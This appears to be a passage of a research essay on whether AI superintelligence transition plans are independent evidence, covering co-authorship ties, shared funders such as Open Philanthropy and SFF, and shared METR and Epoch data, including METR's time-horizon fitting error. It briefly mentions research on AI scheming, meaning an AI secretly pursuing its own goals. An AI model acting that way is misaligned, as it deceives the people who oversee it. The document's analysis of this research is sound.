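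The 83.1% is less striking than it looks because it appears to leave out every link that involves a mixed author, and mixed authors are 51% of the network. It therefore describes the separation between the two pure groups, not the whole network. The three percentages fit together exactly if those links are left out. A rate of 73.5% implies about 2.8 links between safety authors for each link that crosses the two fields, and 68.2% implies about 2.1 links between ethics authors, so 4.9 of every 5.9 links are within a field, or 83.1%. If authors in the two pure groups had picked their partners at random, about half of the links would have stayed within a field.

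Other results point to a real but moderate divide. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author could reach each other in five links or fewer, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields, but the top 1% still lay on 52.9% in the shuffled networks, so much of that concentration comes from the shape of the network rather than the divide between the fields.

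The study provides little direct evidence about the transition plans. It covers conference papers, while the plans are essays, websites, policy reports and books, and several plan authors rarely publish at such conferences. It leaves out preprints and forum posts, where much of the argument about superintelligence takes place. Co-authorship also doesn't measure agreement, as Roytburg and Miller acknowledge when they call it a proxy for collaboration. The study does suggest that safety researchers seldom write papers with the people most likely to question why they worry about superintelligence at all. A plan can get many rounds of comments from colleagues without anyone raising that question.

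### A field that trains its own members

In a 2024 ethnography of AI safety, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues traced how the field became so connected. They described it as a single "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge, with roots in research on existential risk and in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. They looked at four activities that hold the community together: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They opened with the example of an imagined student who reads *Superintelligence* in a campus group, takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers on the community's forums.

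That account fits the AI Futures Project, whose work is forecasting, and MIRI, whose founder wrote for the same forums. It fits Eric Schmidt, Hendrycks's co-author and a former chief executive of Google, much less well. Ahmed and colleagues studied the field around 2022 and 2023, when donors had recently put large sums into it and before most of the plans existed. They showed that the field has shared institutions, but an analysis of institutions can't show how much any individual's beliefs depend on them.

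Transformer's more recent article argues that the field is still insular. Researchers who expected superintelligence within a few years found universities and peer review too slow, so they set up their own training programmes, nonprofits and forums. One chief executive told Transformer that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. The article cites a paper that compares research on scheming (an AI system secretly pursuing its own goals) to studies of ape language fifty years ago. Enthusiasm led the researchers in those studies to read too much into what they saw. According to that paper, a small, overlapping set of authors wrote most of the papers on scheming, and most of these authors already believed that superintelligence was near.

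The Alignment Forum, where many of these researchers publish, admits only people who have earned the trust of existing members. This may keep out poor work, but it also makes members more likely to hear the same opinions repeatedly. The AI researcher David Krueger found that colleagues outside universities gave three reasons for not publishing in mainstream venues. One was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

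The article also describes a filter inside companies. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the bar for claims about how good AI will be was much lower than the bar for claims about its harms. If that is right, company evidence for the speed claim deserves less weight, since evidence against it would be less likely to come out, and warnings about control deserve more, because they got through despite the filter. But Transformer also argues that companies advertise danger to present themselves as the responsible builders, which weakens the case for giving their warnings more weight. Transformer gets its money from the same network, since its main funder is also one of the largest funders of AI safety, so its criticism at least comes from people with a reason to avoid it.

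### Colleagues who part ways

People with shared employers often reach opposite conclusions about strategy. After leaving OpenAI, Amodei built a competing company and Aschenbrenner called for an American race to superintelligence, while Kokotajlo, who also left, now recommends holding back superintelligence until about 2040. Even within AI safety, Hendrycks has dismissed mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks, as "misguided" and blamed its popularity partly on Anthropic's leaders. These disputes suggest that people with such ties are more likely to share premises than recommendations.

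The plans offer some support for this. Of the nine, only those by the three former OpenAI employees make the speed, compute and two-power claims in full and the control claim with qualifications. All three writers think people can manage the control problem with enough skill or time, a natural view for people who once worked for a company trying to build the technology.

Comparing all the plans gives a less clear result. All nine make the speed and control claims at least in part, so ties can't predict anything about those two. On the compute and two-power claims, two plans match if both include the claim or both leave it out. Counting the widely known ties, the ten pairs of plans one step apart match in 11 of 20 cases and the other pairs in 29 of 52, almost the same rate. OpenAI's short post, which mentions neither claim, strongly affects this result. Without it, pairs one step apart match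 in 10 of 12 cases and the others in 27 of 44. With so few plans, one different judgement about what an author meant could change the comparison.

Leaving an employer doesn't make someone an independent source on the premises. A person who quits because a company is moving too fast usually takes the company's expectations about AI very seriously, perhaps more seriously than the colleagues who stay. Kokotajlo was writing about decisive strategic advantage in 2019, before he joined OpenAI, so that interest didn't come from his job there. His case looks more like selection than influence, and he and his colleagues may share ideas because they had read the same things before they joined.

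Some people who have worked together do not share even the same premises. Narayanan sat on the UK review panel with Bengio and Christiano and still rejects the speed claim. LeCun worked in Hinton's laboratory in the 1980s, and the two now disagree publicly about how dangerous AI is.

Shared employment can't explain the whole agreement either. If we set aside OpenAI's post and the four other plans that are one step from it, *A Narrow Path*, *Superintelligence Strategy*, Google DeepMind's paper and MIRI's treaty would remain. All four make the speed and control claims at least in part, so removing the most closely connected plans changes as little here as it did for Pennell and Reichler's climate models.

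## Shared funders

Organisations can share funders even if their staff have never worked together. Most of the research institutes behind the transition plans are nonprofits, and much of their income comes from two fortunes. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, supply most of the money given away by Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It is by far the biggest funder in AI safety, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, and it usually finds grantees through its own research rather than applications. Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype, is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which asks a panel of outside "recommenders" where the money should go.

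### Who paid for what

MIRI has drawn on both fortunes. Open Philanthropy gave it $3.75 million in 2017 (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*), $2.65 million in 2019 (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*) and $7.7 million in 2020. The 2020 grant equalled MIRI's total spending that year, its highest between 2019 and 2023, according to *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024). MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 people gave $1.8 million in late 2025, and that SFF matched $1.6 million of it. Early in 2026 an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and Moskovitz gave $10 million, or 61% of the total from these four sources.

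The table lists grants to organisations that wrote plans, or that supply plan authors with research.

| Organisation | Part in the plans | Open Philanthropy or Moskovitz | SFF, 2025 | SFF, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Drafted the treaty | $3.75M (2017), $2.65M (2019), $7.7M (2020), $10M (2026) | $1.6M | — |
| AI Futures Project | *AI 2027* and Plan A | — | $2.0M | $1.3M |
| Center for AI Safety (CAIS) | Hendrycks directs it | $5.2M (2022) | $1.1M, with its Action Fund | $0.5M |
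| RAND | Strategy of keeping options open | $15.5M (2023), for AI and biosecurity | $1.0M | — |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown | Research on chips and China | $55M (2019), $42M (2021) | — | — |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | Policy research | — | $0.8M | $0.8M |
| Epoch AI | Data on compute and AI progress | Grant to its forerunner | — | $0.6M |
| OpenAI | Published *People must remain in control of the future* | $30M (2017) | — | — |

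A dash means that the grant pages, fund lists and press reports used for the table show no grant, though there may still be one. Open Philanthropy has supported GovAI, for example. The SFF amounts include matching pledges, which pay out only if other donors also give. Moskovitz joined Tallinn in funding SFF's 2026 round and supplied most of the money Epoch received from it. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — Research on Trends in Machine Learning* records the earlier grant to Jaime Sevilla's research group, which became Epoch.

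Other donors are tied to these two. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, ran an early AI safety grant competition with $10 million from Elon Musk and $1.2 million from Open Philanthropy. MIRI researchers had a share in four of the grants. Eric Schmidt, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, also gives through his foundation, Schmidt Sciences. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Schmidt Sciences, Tallinn, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as backers of a fund of over $10 million. Governments also fund research alongside these sources. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs a £27 million programme of alignment research whose partners include Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences.

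The donors have also invested in Anthropic. Tallinn led its $124 million round in 2021, and Moskovitz and Schmidt took part.

If gifts and investments both count, nine of the 36 pairs of plans share a funder. These pairs link MIRI, the AI Futures Project, Hendrycks and colleagues, Amodei and OpenAI. Six of the nine have none of the direct ties through employers or co-authors described earlier. Neither Aschenbrenner nor ControlAI, the group behind *A Narrow Path*, appears in SFF's lists for 2025 and 2026, and Google funds DeepMind.

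### Selection, reward and staffing

A funder can make a field more uniform by choosing people who already agree with it, which makes their agreement weaker evidence even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 60% of researchers accept a claim if it is true and 40% accept it if it is false. An endorsement from a random researcher multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1.5. Suppose also that a funder supports 80% of those who accept the claim and 10% of those who doubt it. Among funded researchers, 92% accept the claim if it is true and 84% if it is false, so an endorsement from one of them multiplies the odds by only 1.1. Doubt from a funded researcher cuts the odds roughly in half, while doubt from a random researcher cuts them by a third.

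A donor can also reward agreement. Grantees who expect to apply again may drop their doubts, or keep them private.

Shared funders' least visible effect is on which questions people are paid to study. If a donor pays ten people to work out how inspectors could verify a treaty on chips, and nobody to ask whether AI will keep needing so many chips, the published work will mostly rest on the assumption that it will. This can happen even if all ten are honest and free to write what they like.

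Each of these mechanisms should produce different evidence. Selection implies that authors held their views before the first grant. If rewards matter, views should change after the money arrives, or drift back when it stops. If staffing matters, grantees should give different answers to the same narrow set of questions. The best test would compare the beliefs of applicants who narrowly won a grant with those of applicants who narrowly lost one, five years later. Funders seldom publish the applications they reject, so outsiders usually can't run this test. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 provided a rough natural experiment, because its charitable fund had given AI safety groups at least $18.7 million that year and then stopped. It would be worth studying what those groups wrote before and after the collapse.

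For the plans, the dates mostly suggest that donors chose people who already held these views. Yudkowsky was writing about superintelligence long before Open Philanthropy existed, and Kokotajlo's essay on decisive strategic advantage came six years before SFF's 2025 grant to his organisation. Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* the year before Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, where he then worked. Bengio warned about extreme risks in 2023, and donors including Tallinn, Schmidt's foundation and Open Philanthropy backed his new laboratory, LawZero, in 2025. The dates can't rule out a subtler incentive, though, because even a donor who never changes anyone's mind may give people a financial reason to keep their views.

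Tallinn has often said that he came to take the danger seriously after reading essays by Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, which Tallinn has funded. His gifts to other organisations may therefore spread premises he took from Yudkowsky, so counting MIRI, Tallinn and the groups he funds as separate believers in the control claim would count Yudkowsky's view several times.

### Grantees who choose grantees

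SFF publishes more than most funders about how it decides. Each recommender states how valuable more money would be to each applicant, and the value falls as the applicant's grant grows. The donor similarly states how much he wants to defer to each recommender. Software simulates many ways of dividing the money, the recommenders discuss the results and revise their figures, and the donor makes the final adjustments.

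Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* names nine of that year's twelve recommenders. Two of them, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, lead MIRI. They sat on the six-person main panel, which recommended only $46,000 of the $1.6 million total for MIRI but $1.53 million of the $2 million for the AI Futures Project. Nearly all of MIRI's money came from a separate three-person panel on freedom, whose members included Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi and thinks nobody should build superintelligence. The published totals don't show how any individual judged an application. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and co-wrote *AI 2027*, among the previous year's recommenders.

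The people choosing the grants already hold the plans' premises. That needn't be improper, since people who know a subject are the obvious choice to judge work on it, but it makes an SFF grant poor evidence that a sceptic found the recipient convincing. SFF also had a fairness panel, whose three members were closer to the AI ethics researchers who seldom write with the safety field. They recommended $1.8 million of that year's $34.3 million, about 5%. Applicants who asked the fairness panel to consider them did much better than that figure suggests, because the other panels also supported many of them. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts AI's share of the round at about $29 million.

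### The argument in Washington

In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It reported that Open Philanthropy had effectively created the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that placed fellows in Senate offices, federal agencies and think tanks, and in 2022 had set aside nearly $3 million for those fellows. Three senators who were leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Politico also described Open Philanthropy's grants to RAND and CSET, and its ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.

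Two critics objected to the network. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that a focus on extinction would steer lawmakers away from the harms AI already causes, such as bias and loss of privacy. She also thought licensing, which several people in the network favoured, would entrench the largest companies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, compared the network to one that Schmidt had built in Washington with his own money.

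The organisations denied that money had shaped their conclusions. RAND cited rules that bar funders from influencing its work, and CSET said it chose its own projects. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said it supports many people who "don't particularly share our concerns around catastrophic risks" and played no active part in screening or placing the fellows. Horizon also denied screening for belief in long-term risk. But Politico found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 saying the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. The document also welcomed people with other views, so it shows a preference rather than a test of belief.

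RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, recommended licensing to Congress, while Anthropic's Jack Clark opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". Open Philanthropy had paid for Matheny's work and its main donor had invested in Clark's company, so shared funding did not make them agree even on that year's main policy question. Politico's evidence on staffing is much stronger. Congress had few experts on AI, and one donor was paying for many of the people who could explain it.

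Sella Nevo, a RAND researcher, gave VentureBeat another explanation for the overlap. He said effective altruists had until recently been one of the main groups working on AI safety and security, so anyone with long experience had probably met them. If he is right, the shared donor partly results from the field's small size.

Open Philanthropy's freedom to support dissent has also depended on its main donors. In 2024 its staff acknowledged that Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, did not consider itself the right funder for some right-of-centre work on AI policy. The staff said they had found other donors for such work, and that good projects were scarcer than money. Critics replied that founders would still avoid topics the main donor disliked. A list of grants can't test that claim, because it doesn't include organisations that were never started.

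### Cremer and Kemp's criticism

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp raised the problem before Politico did. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argued that the study of existential risk was dominated by a small, unrepresentative group, relied on contested assumptions about technology and the long-term future, and depended on a few wealthy donors, which discouraged criticism. They wanted more varied funding and more open decisions. In a post announcing the paper, they wrote that they had lost friends and collaborators in disputes over publishing it, including over whether donors would stop supporting them and their institutions.

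This is better evidence of self-censorship than of punishment. It shows that people in the field expected criticism to cost them money, which can keep them quiet even if they are wrong. Critics have since said that the large AI safety funders judge most grants informally, without published scoring criteria. Rejected applicants therefore can't tell whether the funder objected to the quality of their work or to its conclusions, so even a fair funder may appear to punish dissent.

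Defenders of the donors reply that few other people wanted to pay for this work, and that breaking up a fund doesn't create new donors. Open Philanthropy's staff say that they support people who criticise them. One of their critics agreed, but doubted that Good Ventures would be as tolerant. Defenders can also point to a public contest in 2022 that offered prizes for the best criticism of effective altruism. A prize is useful for encouraging critics whom the judges find reasonable, but does little for someone who rejects the judges' assumptions. Whoever was right about dissent, the collapse of FTX later that year supported one part of the criticism, because organisations that had relied on a single donor lost their income at once.

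### New money

Governments have since become large funders. One 2026 tally of the field's published grants dates the change to about 2023, when national AI safety institutes began to spend. It lists about $339 million from eight public programmes, including $159 million from the British institute. Since 2024, public money has made up most of the new funding in the tally, although philanthropists have still given more in total. Most of the public money has gone to testing, technical research and grant programmes rather than to the organisations that write transition plans, so it has done little to make the plans' authors more independent of their donors.

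Money from AI companies may matter more. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and its employees have begun turning their shares into cash through a $6 billion sale. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* describes a new fund based on the expectation that "a lot of philanthropic money is about to arrive". A nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI also makes grants, and one of OpenAI's co-founders runs the nonprofit's AI resilience team.

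Critics worry that people who grew rich from Anthropic will become the main supporters of the groups that are supposed to scrutinise it. Without any donor needing to threaten anyone, thousands of separate gifts would favour groups whose work suits Anthropic's approach over groups that want to stop the company. One critic has proposed a test. If the worry is justified, Anthropic wealth should supply more than 40% of the money for AI safety nonprofits within five years, and groups that recommend binding limits on AI companies should grow more slowly than the rest.

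The main objection is that Anthropic's staff disagree with one another and may give to the company's opponents, as employees of drug companies sometimes do. New government and foundation money could also reduce their influence. The reply most relevant to the transition plans is that Anthropic's hiring selects for shared views. People who join usually already believe that powerful AI is coming soon and that careful companies should build it, so their gifts would support views they held before they had money to give.

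### The same donors on both sides

Organisations with the same donors don't all recommend the same things, so donors don't determine their conclusions. In 2026 Tallinn gave $1,017,000 and Moskovitz $480,000 to PauseAI Global, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. In the same round they gave $254,000 and $785,000 respectively to the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. Dean Ball, one of its fellows, had helped write the Trump administration's 2025 plan for winning the AI race.

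MIRI's conclusions are harder to attribute to its funding. According to MIRI (2025), it spent its first two decades mainly on technical research and then turned to warning the public about the race. When it made this change, it was living on reserves from gifts made in 2020 and 2021. It had held no formal fundraiser since 2019 and was under little pressure to please a donor. Moskovitz's $10 million came after MIRI had published its treaty, so the gift can't explain the treaty. MIRI also wants to stop the kind of work done by Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested. He told Politico in 2023 that any returns on that investment would go back into philanthropy, which weakens the suspicion that he gives to protect it.

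Epoch is a smaller example of a funder tolerating dissent. Ege Erdil, who thinks an early intelligence explosion is much less likely than Kokotajlo does, worked there until 2025, when he left to co-found a company that aims to automate work. Moskovitz still put $542,000 into Epoch in 2026.

The pattern for premises is different. Leaving aside OpenAI's short post, six pairs of plans share a donor, and the plans in each pair agree on whether to include the compute claim and the two-power claim. The other pairs agree in 25 of 44 cases. But Aschenbrenner's essay and *A Narrow Path* also include both claims and have no recorded donor in common with the rest, so shared donors aren't needed to explain the agreement. The other pairs agree less often because Google DeepMind's paper and the 2024 scientists' paper leave out one or both claims.

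Donors seem to tolerate disagreement about how to respond to AI risk more readily than doubt about whether the risk is real. Open Philanthropy filed its grants to MIRI under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". An institute that wants to ban superintelligence and one that wants America to build it first can both apply to such a programme. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, would have had to dispute the programme's premise in their application.

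## Shared data and borrowed forecasts

Two organisations supply many of the numbers behind the transition plans without having written a plan themselves. METR measures how hard a task AI systems can complete, and Epoch AI estimates how much compute developers use and how quickly their algorithms improve. Authors who have never worked together and have different donors can use the same figures to estimate how soon superintelligence might arrive. A mistake in the figures would then affect all their plans.

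### Where the dates come from

METR reports its results as time horizons, using a method described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It hires skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI system then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time t, the curve puts the system's chance of success at

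1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that the system has an even chance of completing, and β controls how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures how hard the work is, not how long the system takes, which is usually much less. METR (2026) estimated in January that the longest horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and about every 89 days since 2024.

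The AI Futures Project relies heavily on this trend. In the introduction to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) list their sources as trend extrapolations, wargames, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI and their own record of successful forecasts. They also mention that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Both methods in the scenario's supporting forecast began with METR's data. One extended the time horizons, and the other started from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR built. Nikola Jurkovic, who worked on that forecast, is now at METR. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) calls METR's trend "the best individual piece of evidence for forecasting coding automation". It also cites Anthropic's revenue and, with less weight, the opinions of researchers at AI companies.

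In *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark set out Anthropic's evidence. They start with METR's time horizons, which they say double roughly every four months, and then cite two public benchmarks and Anthropic's internal data. They give Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of about an hour and a half, but METR's January table lists one hour, and they don't explain the difference.

Aschenbrenner wrote *Situational Awareness* nine months before METR published its first time horizons. He used Epoch's estimates of the compute used to train GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4, and a long-run trend of about threefold annual growth in the compute behind leading models. He added a similar rate of improvement in algorithms, also based partly on Epoch's research, and expected another jump by 2027 as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

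| Plan | Timeline statement | Evidence its authors cite |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* and Plan A | Superintelligence in 2030 unless governments act | METR's horizons; Anthropic's revenue; forecasts by company executives and researchers; wargames; experience at OpenAI |
| Anthropic, which Amodei leads | Tasks that take a person weeks could come within reach in 2027 | METR's horizons; two public benchmarks; internal data |
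| *Situational Awareness* | AGI by 2027 | Epoch's estimates of compute and algorithmic progress; benchmark scores |

The three plans rest on at least two separate measurements, because a mistake in Epoch's compute estimates would not change a model's score on METR's tasks. But the AI Futures Project and Anthropic both use METR's data, and the AI Futures Project also uses Anthropic's revenue as evidence, so their two dates are much closer to one independent source than to two.

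Epoch's and METR's data show how quickly AI has improved so far. The speed claim also depends on automated research accelerating that progress, which in turn depends on the returns to research effort. Epoch's researchers also produced some of the best-known estimates of those returns.

### Figures from inside the companies

The most direct evidence about automated research comes from the companies doing it. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, and that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic thinks this figure is also too high, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate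 how much AI helps them.

Some internal measurements use Claude to judge Claude. To test research judgement, Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked models what they would have done next. A separate Claude model preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

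Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, even for people who had seen it. METR took no payment for its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, published in September (METR, 2026), but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. These disclosures make METR a more credible check, but readers still have to trust two organisations because they cannot see most of the data.

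### How one error travelled

Until 3 March 2026, METR's software mistakenly included a penalty that pulled β towards zero, which made every fitted curve slightly too flat. A flatter curve tends to lengthen the 50% horizon of strong systems, which succeed on most of the tasks, and to shorten that of weak ones. For example, a system that succeeds on 65% of four-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of 11.2 hours if β is 0.6, but 13.8 hours if β is 0.5. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, as METR (2026) explained later that month. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model at the time, fell from 14.5 hours to just under 12.

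Some forecasters had already used the higher figures. The newsletter *AGI Progress Journal* put 870 minutes (14.5 hours) into its forecasting model and called the result a "MAJOR update". It calculated a doubling time of 49 days from the jump since GPT-5.2, released 56 days earlier, and suggested that Anthropic had made a breakthrough. The essay *METR Time Horizons* took METR's January values as a sign that AGI was a median of three years away.

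The correction changed these inferences less than one might expect because it also lowered the estimated horizons of neighbouring models. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives Opus 4.6 twice the horizon of GPT-5.2, which still implies a doubling in about 56 days. A 20% cut in horizon equals about a third of a doubling, so if horizons double every four months, it delays any milestone on the 50% trend by less than six weeks.

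Neither of the two plans that use METR's data changed its dates because of the correction. Anthropic's essay and the AI Futures Project's update both came out afterwards. The essay used the corrected 12 hours, while the update doesn't mention the correction. The update moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. His forecast uses the 80% horizon, the length of task at which a system succeeds four times in five. The mistake had made 80% horizons too short, particularly for older models, so correcting it gave him a higher starting point but a slower trend.

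Kokotajlo's own choices mattered much more. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, and he now requires a horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours. Reaching that would take 10.7 doublings, or 43 months at his new doubling time of four months and 59 months at his previous one of 5.5 months. Lowering his requirement from three years to one removed about six more months. His forecast date is earlier than this extrapolation implies because his model also allows AI to speed up research.

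The choice of tasks and fitting method can also change a horizon by more than the mistake did. METR's post gives several estimates for Opus 4.6.

| Calculation | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Before the correction | 14 h 30 min |
| After the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | About 9 h |
| Adjusting for errors in the estimated task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
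| Using only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks, with the same adjustment for errors | 5 h 20 min |

METR stresses that the adjustments for errors are very uncertain. It had measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. When it enlarged the task suite in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one GPT-4 version fell by 57%. Such shifts shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. These uncertainties carry over to every forecast that uses METR's trend.

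### Beyond sixteen hours

METR warns on its tracker that "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". It added the warning in May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizon it put at 16 hours or more. The suite has no task longer than 30 hours, so a system that can do most of the long tasks could have a horizon of 20 hours or 200. METR had already called the suite "nearly saturated" in a February 2026 progress report. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues titled their November update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026).

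This weakens the measure in the range where the speed claim most needs testing. If progress stalled at 20 hours, METR's chart could look much the same as if it had continued. Forecasters then have to rely more on company figures and their own judgement.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, described such a case on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. In January 2026 she had forecast that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. After Opus 4.6 she raised her guess to over 100 hours, although she noted that the model's confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Among her reasons, she cited demonstrations outside METR's suite, such as AI agents writing a C compiler, and Opus 4.6's success, at least some of the time, on 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Her argument rests on more than the headline number, but people who repeat her conclusion may leave out the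 reasons.

### Forecasts built from other forecasts

In February 2026 Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, published a model that predicts 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. METR describes it as having only eight parameters and being based on the AI Futures Project's model, which uses METR's time horizons. Someone who cites the two models as separate forecasts is citing much of the same data and some of the same assumptions twice.

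In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, showed how sensible people who learn from one another's conclusions can all end up wrong through what economists now call information cascades. Suppose superintelligence is in fact decades away. Analysts announce one at a time whether they think it is "soon" or "far", without giving reasons. Each starts from even odds and has private evidence that points the right way 60% of the time, so a single piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, in the direction it points.

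Ana has misleading evidence and says "soon", and then Ben does the same. Carla's evidence points to "far", but she can infer that Ana and Ben both had evidence for "soon". Her odds are 1.5 × 1.5 / 1.5, or 1.5 to 1 in favour of "soon", so she says "soon" against her own evidence. Dev realises that Carla would have said so whatever her evidence was, so he learns nothing from her verdict and is in the same position as she was. If a hundred more analysts join them, their agreement will still rest on what Ana and Ben saw.

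Two consecutive analysts are both misled with probability 0.16 and both right with probability 0.36. If they disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the process starts again. The chance that everyone eventually settles on the wrong answer is therefore 0.16/0.52, or 31%. By contrast, the majority of 101 analysts who each reported their own evidence would be right about 98% of the time. Cascades are also fragile. If Carla published her evidence, the next analyst with evidence for "far" would face even odds and could reasonably trust that evidence.

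People who see others' estimates move their own towards them. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues published an experiment in which 144 students in Zurich estimated quantities such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy. Each student estimated each quantity five times and earned money for accuracy. When students could see other people's answers between rounds, their estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's average did not become more accurate.

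Simon Farrell replied that the typical student in the same data had become more accurate. Both results can be true, because the average squared error of individuals equals the squared error of the group's mean plus the variance of their estimates. If people move towards an unchanged mean, the variance falls and individuals become more accurate on average, but the mean does not. Discussion among AI forecasters may therefore help a policymaker who asks one of them for a date, but a policymaker who treats their narrow range as a measure of uncertainty will be overconfident.

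### Whom forecasters defer to

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), Sam Clarke wrote that he suspected people were treating one another's AI timelines as independent when they all came from "the same (e.g.) ten people". He asked people to say whom they were deferring to, and how, whenever they gave a timeline.

In October 2022, Clarke and a colleague, McCaffary, also surveyed users of the EA Forum and LessWrong, two sites where people discuss AI risk. They asked users to name the three people or sources they deferred to most on AI timelines, and 91 replied. Respondents most often named themselves and Cotra, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, each named at least about twice as often as anyone below them. Few respondents deferred to surveys of AI experts.

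The sample was small and self-selected, and the respondents were forum users, not people who had written plans. The survey also didn't measure how much weight respondents gave each name. Those who answered "myself" may still have deferred to others, since one reader of the results admitted that Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates had shaped even the views he thought of as his own. But the five people named most often after "myself" have ties to the plans or their data. Kokotajlo's and Yudkowsky's organisations wrote two of the plans, METR grew out of Christiano's organisation and now employs Cotra, and Karnofsky commented on *When AI builds itself*.

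A reply to Clarke's post shows how a chain of deference can look like a consensus. In 2018 the writer heard more than a dozen people say that AI would soon reach a certain milestone. When asked why, they said that smart people they trusted had told them. A couple of those trusted people had heard it from others, who had heard it from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The dozen forecasts together provided roughly as much evidence as his alone, which proved correct about a year later.

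### Does it matter if somebody checks?

Forecasters can reasonably reply that they should use the best data available. Someone who ignored METR's measurements to stay independent would probably make worse forecasts, and shared data is much less dangerous if somebody checks it. METR does much of this checking itself. It publishes its analysis code and much of its data, has explained its own mistake, and has tested many alternatives to its method. Outsiders have refitted the data with other statistical models. In a January 2026 note, one of the original paper's main authors warned that many people overstate the precision of METR's results and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support. Some users take such warnings seriously. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* lists METR's trend among its reasons for expecting faster progress, but calls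 the jump in early 2026 an unreliable measurement.

Checking a shared source makes it more reliable, but it still counts as one source. If five plans cite the same dataset, which has a likelihood ratio of 3, counting them as independent would raise a 20% prior to 98%, while counting the dataset once would raise it to 43%. Even if careful checking doubled the likelihood ratio to 6, the probability would be only 60%.

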